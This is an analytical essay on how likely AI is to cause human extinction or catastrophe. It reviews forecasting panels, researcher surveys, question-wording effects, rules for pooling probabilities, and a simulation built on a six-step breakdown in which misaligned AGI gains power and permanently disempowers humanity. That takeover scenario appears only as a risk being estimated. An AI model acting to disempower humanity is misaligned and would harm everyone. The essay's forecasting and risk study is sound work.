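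The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what was going to happen.

Alexander then looked for a better argument behind Cowen's words. One possibility was that extinction is just one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a chance of about 1 percent. But the same method could be applied to the starship. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists, long dead, or in need of uranium, and each added possibility would lower the estimated danger to Earth. Counting outcomes gives sensible probabilities only if the outcomes are equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are. Another possible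 argument was that people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compared this with doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet done a study.

Alexander, whose own estimate for extinction was 33 percent, is right that ignorance does not support a very low number. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes a similar point against a blogger who criticises pessimists for overconfidence: if the future is hard to predict, that also counts against extreme confidence that things will go well.

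However, Alexander also says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 percent, which has the same problem he found in Cowen's argument. A person who divides the future into "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't" gets 50 percent for extinction. If they divide it into extinction, survival without control, and survival with control, each gets a third. Finer divisions lower the number further, and total uncertainty gives no reason to choose one division over another. Alexander says that any figure other than 50 percent needs a specific argument behind it. The sceptic's 20 percent for the flawed case therefore needs one, and so does the 0.5 percent that would keep another sceptic below the floor.

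## What surveys and forecasting panels report

Several groups have asked forecasters, AI researchers and the public how likely an AI catastrophe is. The median answers range from one in 30 million to about 50 percent, depending on who answered and how the question was worded.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most recent detailed figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions.

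In the ninth wave of its survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. It gives no superforecaster median for this question.

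Even the slow scenario includes a good deal of progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, quotes the version from an earlier wave. In that version, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would have taken an experienced person eight hours in 2025 by the end of 2030, though it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The post criticises the survey for giving panellists no option slower than "slow". One of the panel's researchers replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered slower progress.

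Getting a single number for the century requires weighting the scenarios. In the panel's first published results, the average expert predicted that in 2030 about 28 percent of panellists would choose the slow scenario as the best description of what had happened, and 23 percent the rapid one. That leaves 49 percent for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2 and 10 percent, the weighted total is between 3.8 and 7.8 percent.

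This is only a rough guide, because the weights are predicted vote shares. The institute first presented them as probabilities, then corrected its wording after critics explained the difference. For example, a panellist might see a 51 percent chance of explosive progress that everyone would recognise, and otherwise expect almost none. That panellist might enter 51 percent for the rapid scenario, or 100 percent, the share of votes it would receive in the likelier case.

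The median expert therefore probably puts the chance of a mass-death catastrophe by 2100 well above 1 percent. However, half of the experts gave 2 percent or less in the slow scenario. Some of those who also expect slow progress may put the overall chance below 1 percent, but the median is not enough to determine how many.

In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

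They also disagreed about which disasters to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15 percent and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30 percent. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If a nuclear war began after an AI system misread a radar signal, some panellists would presumably count it as an AI catastrophe and others would not, so two people who expect the same future can report different probabilities.

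### Smaller disasters and the Delphi study

The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. The institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent.

Studies with a low threshold can produce alarming headlines. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, a university news release, describes a three-round Delphi study by Alexander Saeri, Peter Slattery and colleagues, in which experts answered anonymously and could revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. The 272 experts judged that, if business continued as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years.

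The researchers defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A mass-death catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, so the study sets no floor on the probability of one.

The Delphi results are hard to reconcile even with the panel's forecasts for smaller events. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. The panel's experts put the chance of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2031 at no more than 25 percent. The 18 risks must overlap, and only the Delphi study counts intangible harm, so the two sets of results may not contradict each other outright. One reader of the Delphi study wondered whether its experts would have given similar numbers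 for the same harms from any cause. If so, they may have attributed to AI some dangers that would exist without it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about mass death before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

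The tournament used the same definition of mass death as the 2026 panel, so the two sets of medians are easy to compare:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters (88 people) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2022 AI experts (30 people) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 panel experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 panel experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

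Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For 2030, the figures were 0.0001 and 0.02 percent. The median superforecaster's estimate was thus above 1 percent for mass death this century but below 1 percent for extinction. A floor of 1 percent on extinction by AI therefore implies that most of these superforecasters were unreasonable.

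The 2022 experts gave a higher probability without assuming anything about progress than the 2026 experts gave when assuming rapid progress. Recruitment may explain the difference. About 42 percent of the tournament's specialists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. The figures for AI also come from only about 30 experts, and a different 30 could easily have had a different median.

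Across both groups, individual answers for extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million or lower at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th. Seven people fell outside even this range by entering exactly zero. Some of them may have been rounding down a tiny number, but a literal zero would break Cromwell's rule. A ceiling of 90 percent would have excluded hardly anyone in the tournament.

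Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm their existing beliefs, with little risk that events would embarrass them. People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants would be. The two sides remained about 20 percentage points apart after a later attempt to bring them together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

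The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The participants' overestimates of other people's worry are stronger evidence, because they had spent months hearing from the people whose forecasts they were predicting.

### What the early results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. Language models also did better than expected on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

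| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much this should count. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists, but that assumes the results were independent, when the same rapid improvement in AI contributed to all of them. The true ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65 to 1, and it measures how well each group understood the speed of AI progress.

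Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. On questions about green technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the specialists had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and with AI they happened to be closer to the truth.

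The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.38 percent and the experts put it at 3 percent. Given the weak correlations, the superforecasters' record and the experts' better guesses about AI benchmarks provide little reason to prefer either estimate.

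Still, a superforecaster whose low estimate depended on slow progress has a reason to raise it. The 2026 panel's experts thought mass death by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. If rapid progress raised a superforecaster's estimate of extinction by the same factor, 0.38 percent would become 1.9 percent. A superforecaster who had expected even very capable AI to remain controllable could leave the estimate unchanged.

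Some forecasters who are very worried about AI have predicted its short-term progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The respondents' median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. This is evidence that they don't exaggerate everything about AI, but the benchmarks did not test their beliefs about what high-level machine intelligence would do to humanity.

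### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figure in this literature is a median of 5 percent, from a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals.

The researchers asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. One had no further conditions, another covered only catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI, and a third covered only the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

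Citing the 5 percent as the risk of extinction this century changes both the outcome and the time period. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of their probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and some mentioned other disasters in their comments. Only one version of the question had a deadline, which was 2123.

The unrestricted version had a median of 5 percent, so the 10 percent came from one of the narrower questions. The group's answers are therefore inconsistent, because a narrower outcome can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Each individual may still have been consistent, since different people answered each version. The results are enough to say that typical answers were in the single digits or around 10 percent, but not whether the typical researcher is nearer to 5 or 10.

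On the unrestricted question, the mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median. The lower half of the answers averaged at most 5 percent, so the upper half averaged at least 27 percent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, which cannot be seen from the median alone.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. One researcher might think a 1 percent risk is enough reason to stop, while another might put the risk at 30 percent but oppose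 a slowdown because less careful companies would take the lead.

### An open question gives a different picture

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Instead of asking for probabilities, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Three percent named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) or jobs (7 percent). Asked to compare benefits with risks, 87 percent said the benefits were greater or the two were balanced.

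The paper presents the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's interest in speculative long-term dangers. It also criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and argues that asking them for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

Both surveys can accurately reflect what researchers think. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent doesn't expect it to happen, and may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Researchers can also be optimistic about AI and still see a substantial chance of disaster. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group gave at least a 5 percent chance of something as bad as extinction.

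Open-ended questions mostly show what comes to mind first. According to Rethink Priorities, the Existential Risk Observatory asked members of the public to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents included AI without being prompted. A person who left AI out may never have considered it, or may have thought it slightly less likely than nuclear war. The University College London survey is better evidence about researchers' priorities, and it shows that few of them regard extinction as the main problem with AI.

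### Who answers

Most people who receive these surveys never reply. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and heard from roughly 15 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 and report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3 percent of those invited. If those who didn't reply think very differently, the true median for everyone invited could be almost any value.

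Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the AI Impacts survey and declined to answer because many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered but later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who have less email, and people who are eager to be heard.

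AI Impacts took steps to reduce this kind of bias. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it paid participants. About 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey. Its best evidence is that participants who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. The result therefore did not come from enthusiasts for the subject.

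That check can't detect people like Dietterich, who stayed away because they disapproved. AI Impacts guessed from an informal poll of 12 people that they might make up as many as 10 percent of non-respondents, though it thought this unlikely. Suppose they did make up 10 percent, that all of them would have answered below 5 percent, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The objectors would then be 8.5 percent of everyone invited, and the median for that whole group would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5 percent. So a moderate number of objectors would leave the median unchanged, although such a small poll can't rule out a much larger number.

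Nonresponse can also bias estimates downward. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

Selection has a much larger effect when organisers choose participants for their interest in the danger. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

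These answers would put the floor at 5 percent and the ceiling at 95 percent, but few people who find the danger negligible would have received an invitation, because few of them work in the field. One critic estimated that the people invited represented only about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers agreed that the sample probably leaned towards people who already considered the risk serious.

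The summit's question also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, which some attendees rated very differently. One attendee put the probability of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it.

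*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted AI Impacts' unrestricted question and put it to the audience before the event began. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, around ten times the researchers' median of 5 percent. The paper suggests that self-selection was one reason for the difference. It also lists the more than two years that had passed, the use of ranges instead of a blank space for answers, and the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question.

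### How the question is asked

Small changes in wording matter even when the same kind of people answer. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, but the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. It also mattered whether respondents chose a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. Forecasts for tasks reached a 50 percent chance in 17 years with the first method and 34 years with the second.

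The largest effect of this kind appeared in a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 30 million.

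That is 600,000 times lower than 2 percent. For extinction from any cause, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. New facts about AI or any other danger could not have caused these drops.

The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the difference in answers. The "1 in X" format may encourage people to think of lotteries and freak accidents, while percentages draw them towards the range from 1 to 99. The examples may also have influenced answers by suggesting that unlikely things have chances of one in millions. One commenter proposed separating the two effects by giving one group rare examples as percentages and another group common examples as odds.

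It is also unclear which answer to believe. Asking for a percentage may have raised the higher figure, and thinking about lightning may have lowered the other. Most people in the sample probably had no settled number in mind before being asked.

Whether experts and superforecasters would shift in the same way matters more for a floor. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect in these groups, since most of the experts already had views on AI risk and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic answered that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000, their median estimates for extinction by AI would fall to about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, respectively. These factors are hypothetical, and the employee agreed that researchers have hardly studied how to forecast low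 probabilities.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5 percent when they meant a tiny probability. A researcher who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave much higher answers, which are unlikely to be confused attempts to express tiny ones. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, although they had presumably had more opportunity to compare AI with other rare dangers.

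This is a good defence of the 5 percent median, but it works less well near 1 percent, where people most often propose a floor. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0 and 1 percent might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. A researcher who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 and rounds it up to 1 percent looks the same in the data as one who believes it is 1 percent. Counting the respondents at or above 1 percent to show how few experts fall below the floor will therefore include some who are far below it.

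## How much weight to give other people's probabilities

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 close to zero, then learns that some well-informed people put it at 10 or 20 percent. A common argument is that the sceptic must now move up to at least 1 percent. Giving 10 percent weight to those who say 10 percent, or 5 percent weight to those who say 20 percent, is enough to reach that figure. The arithmetic is the same as for Chappell's mix of methods, with people in place of methods.

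The argument's two premises are that a reasonable person must give the worried people a weight of roughly 5 or 10 percent and that a weighted average is the right way to combine opinions.

### Two pooling rules

Taking a weighted average of probabilities is called linear pooling. The main alternative, geometric pooling, takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds. For two people with weights *w* and 1 − *w*:

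linear: pooled probability = *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂

geometric: pooled odds = (odds₁)^*w* × (odds₂)^(1 − *w*)

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic finished at 0.12 percent for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant at 20 percent. If the two get equal weight, linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, gives about 10 percent. Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are about 0.0012 and 0.25. This gives odds of √(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7 percent.

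| Weight on the worried side | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The pooled probability reaches 1 percent when the worried side gets 4.4 percent of the weight under linear pooling, or about 40 percent under geometric pooling. Someone who gives the worried side a tenth of the weight is therefore above the proposed floor under linear pooling but below it under geometric pooling.

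### The case for geometric pooling

The exact size of a low estimate has little effect on a linear average of probabilities. If one forecaster says 10 percent and another says 1 in 1,000, the linear average is 5.05 percent, and pooling by the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.04 percent. If the second forecaster instead says 1 in 10,000, the linear average falls only to 5.005 percent, while the geometric result falls to 0.33 percent. Defenders of geometric pooling think the larger drop is right, because a forecaster who goes that low presumably has a strong reason.

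Supporters of geometric pooling also like that it gives the same result whether a group pools its probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both sides in the example see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. With equal weights, geometric pooling puts the group at 15 percent in either order. Linear pooling puts it at 53 percent if members pool first and 36 percent if they update first.

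The usual reply is that the weights should have changed once the evidence came in. The worried side thought this evidence 2.8 times as probable as the sceptics did, so it should now get more weight. If its weight rises in proportion, from 50 to 73 percent, linear pooling gives 53 percent whether the pooling is done before or after updating on the evidence.

Geometric pooling also has the better track record. Statisticians tested several rules on forecasts by 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions, and geometric pooling beat both the linear average and the median. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) was 0.116, against 0.122 for linear pooling. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule did, since the geometric score without that weighting was 0.130.

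These results are only weak evidence about AI catastrophe. Geometric pooling tends to produce more extreme numbers, which helps when a crowd is underconfident, as the Metaculus crowd was for years. These questions were also all resolved and scored, and nobody has a comparable record for questions that won't be resolved for decades and on which informed people's probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100.

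### The case for linear pooling

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending linear pooling, describes a situation in which that rule is exactly right. One of several experts has a sound estimate, the others add no information, and nobody can tell which expert is which. If a coin toss had decided whether humanity faces a risk of 0.12 percent or 20 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10 percent, not the 1.7 percent obtained by averaging log odds.

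The essay also shows that geometric pooling can give probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. For example, three experts might consider three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Each expert gives 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the other two. Geometric pooling assigns every outcome 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent. Rescaling the results fixes this, but then the pooled probability of one outcome depends on whether the experts also gave separate probabilities for the others. For AI, the pooled chance of extinction could change because the experts also gave a probability for permanent disempowerment.

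The choice of pooling method can also change decisions. Suppose a person can have a sure gain of 10, or a gamble that pays 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent. Linear pooling values the gamble at about 25 and geometric pooling at about 5, so only linear pooling favors the gamble. If the lower expert instead says one in a billion, the linear value hardly changes, but the geometric value falls to about 0.005, which means that under geometric pooling a single very confident person could lead the group to reject almost any precaution.

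A reader of the essay replied with an example about a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The linear average is about 1 in 100, which would make tickets look like a very good investment. Another reader gave an example with the same numbers but the opposite lesson. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their estimate on the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says 1 in 10.

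The pooling rule can't be chosen from the numbers alone, because the choice depends on why people disagree. Even a leading advocate of geometric pooling recommends linear pooling for combining models whose assumptions exclude one another. The dispute over AI looks much like that, since the two sides have different pictures of what advanced AI will be, and months of argument have hardly changed either side's view. This favours linear pooling. But the weight on the worried side's estimate is then the probability that its picture is right. A sceptic may put that at 2 percent, which makes the pooled figure 0.5 percent.

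Sometimes neither rule is right, because a reasonable probability can be lower than every expert's. Suppose two experts both start at 5 percent, study separate bodies of evidence, and both come down to 1 percent. Each has found evidence that divides the odds by about five. Someone who learns of both findings should divide the original odds by five twice, which gives about 0.2 percent.

### Answers of zero

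Under linear pooling, an answer of zero lowers the average in proportion to that person's weight, but under geometric pooling it makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other answers are. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament entered exactly zero for extinction by AI, so a geometric pool of all the raw answers would be zero.

Analysts usually replace zeros with a small number, but the replacement matters a great deal. Take a group of ten in which nine people say 10 percent and one says zero:

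| Zero replaced by | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| One in a million | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| One in a trillion | 9.0% | 0.9% |

With the last replacement, one person out of ten brings the group's estimate below a 1 percent floor. Some analysts avoid this by moving the most extreme answers to the 5th and 95th percentiles. That is sensible if the extreme answers are careless, but it discards information if someone had a good reason for theirs.

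### Froolow's simulated worlds

The choice of rule made a large difference in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow. Bates wrote it for a contest held by the FTX Future Fund, a now-closed grantmaker. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize from Open Philanthropy, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

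Bates took an earlier report's six-step breakdown of the risk and asked readers of three online forums how likely each step was, given the ones before it. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
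| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Multiplying the averages hides how much people disagreed about each step. To account for this disagreement, Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had devised to study why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times, and each result represented a world humanity might be living in.

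The risk was below 3 percent in about half of the simulated worlds and at least 50 percent in about one in twenty. Low results are common because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, so one low answer can lower the result more than one high answer can raise it. For example, six steps at 60 percent each give 4.7 percent. Changing one step to 10 percent cuts the result to 0.8 percent, while changing one to 100 percent raises it only to 7.8 percent. The headline figure, 1.6 percent, is the geometric mean of the odds across all the simulated worlds.

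Critics objected that someone who has to act needs the arithmetic mean, which is about 9.6 percent. In 7.6 percent of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35 percent. Those worlds alone raise the mean to at least 2.7 percent (0.076 × 0.35), which is more than the headline figure.

Bates replied that the spread matters more than any average, and gave the example of buying a house. The house has a 50 percent chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician named Smith wired it, and a 1 percent chance if someone else did. An owner who finds out which it is will either sell at once or stop worrying, and neither is a sensible response to a risk of 10 percent. This is a good reason to find out who did the wiring, but not to lower the estimate in the meantime. If Smith wired 18 percent of the houses, 10 percent of them will burn each year, and an insurer who set premiums by the geometric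 mean, 2.3 percent, would soon go bankrupt.

A separate objection concerns the shuffling of answers. Imagine one person who gives every step 10 percent and another who gives every step 99 percent. Their totals are one in a million and 94 percent, with an average of 47 percent. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average is only 2.6 percent, because most of the simulated worlds combine one person's optimism about some steps with the other's pessimism about the rest. Mixing makes sense if people's errors on different steps are unrelated. If some people are simply more worried than others across the board, it breaks up views that belong together. Bates found only modest correlations between steps, but keeping each respondent's answers together still changed the results:

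| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shuffled | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The same 42 people's answers therefore support figures from 1.6 to 17.3 percent. All four figures are above 1 percent, but they assume that somebody builds AGI. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 50 percent would get at most 0.8 percent for the century from the lowest figure. The 42 people were also readers of forums where worry about AI is common.

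### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have asked why other people's opinions should influence someone who has already examined the evidence. They usually start with epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it.

In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should become much less confident, since they are equally likely to have made a mistake. Views like this are called conciliatory. Adam Elga defends a strong version, on which a person should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own. That weight has to be based on what the person thought of the peer before the disagreement, or on independent grounds. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a peer as unreliable simply for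 disagreeing.

Thomas Kelly objects that equal weighting leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence about AI really supports 0.1 percent, and one peer has read it correctly while the other has mistakenly arrived at 20 percent. Under equal weighting, both should move to about 10 percent, even though only one of them read the evidence correctly. On Kelly's view, other people's opinions are part of the total evidence, but the original evidence still counts, so the person who judged it well has less reason to move. Conciliationists answer that this advice is hard to follow, because the peer who made the mistake feels just as sure of having read the evidence correctly.

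The difference matters less for a floor than it seems to. On Kelly's view, someone can resist their peers' judgments when the original evidence is strong. The evidence about AI catastrophe is thin and indirect, so even on this view other people's judgments should count for quite a lot. But the view sets no minimum, and a sceptic who has in fact judged the evidence well may stay below 1 percent.

Elga makes an exception for messy disputes such as the one over abortion, in which opponents disagree about a cluster of related questions. He thinks they often have no reason to regard each other as peers. People who disagree about AI risk also tend to disagree about how fast the technology will advance, whether superintelligence is a coherent idea and how far to trust abstract arguments. If a sceptic sets all of that aside, there may be little left by which to judge whether someone who puts the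 risk at 20 percent is a peer. Because the exception is convenient for the sceptic, a dogmatist could abuse it.

Averaging probabilities can also mean deferring twice. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave 0.12 percent after weeks of argument with worried people. If they had already allowed for the chance that the worried side is right, averaging their figure with that side's 20 percent counts the disagreement a second time.

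### Who counts as a peer

People who work on AI risk know the arguments best, but many of them chose the field because they were worried. Bates suggests that this is why the self-described experts gave higher answers than the other respondents. To see how large the effect could be, suppose 1,000 equally capable people study the case for AI risk. Fifty of them put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent and join the field, while the other 950 put it at 0.1 percent and do something else. The median answer in a survey of the field would be 20 percent. Pooling all 1,000 estimates would give 1.1 percent under the linear rule and 0.13 percent under the geometric one.

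Selection may affect the arguments too. People who fear AI spend years looking for ways it could go wrong, and few people have a comparable motive to look for reasons it will go well. The published case for worry may seem stronger to a newcomer partly because more work has gone into it. And if most of those 50 people learned the subject from the same few writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 50 independent judgments would be.

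Worried people can fairly answer that many sceptics have never studied the subject. If half of the 950 only glanced at a headline, they are not peers on this question, and leaving them out raises the linear figure to 2.0 percent. The true proportion is hard to know, because people who look into an argument and find it silly seldom write up their reasons and so resemble people who never looked.

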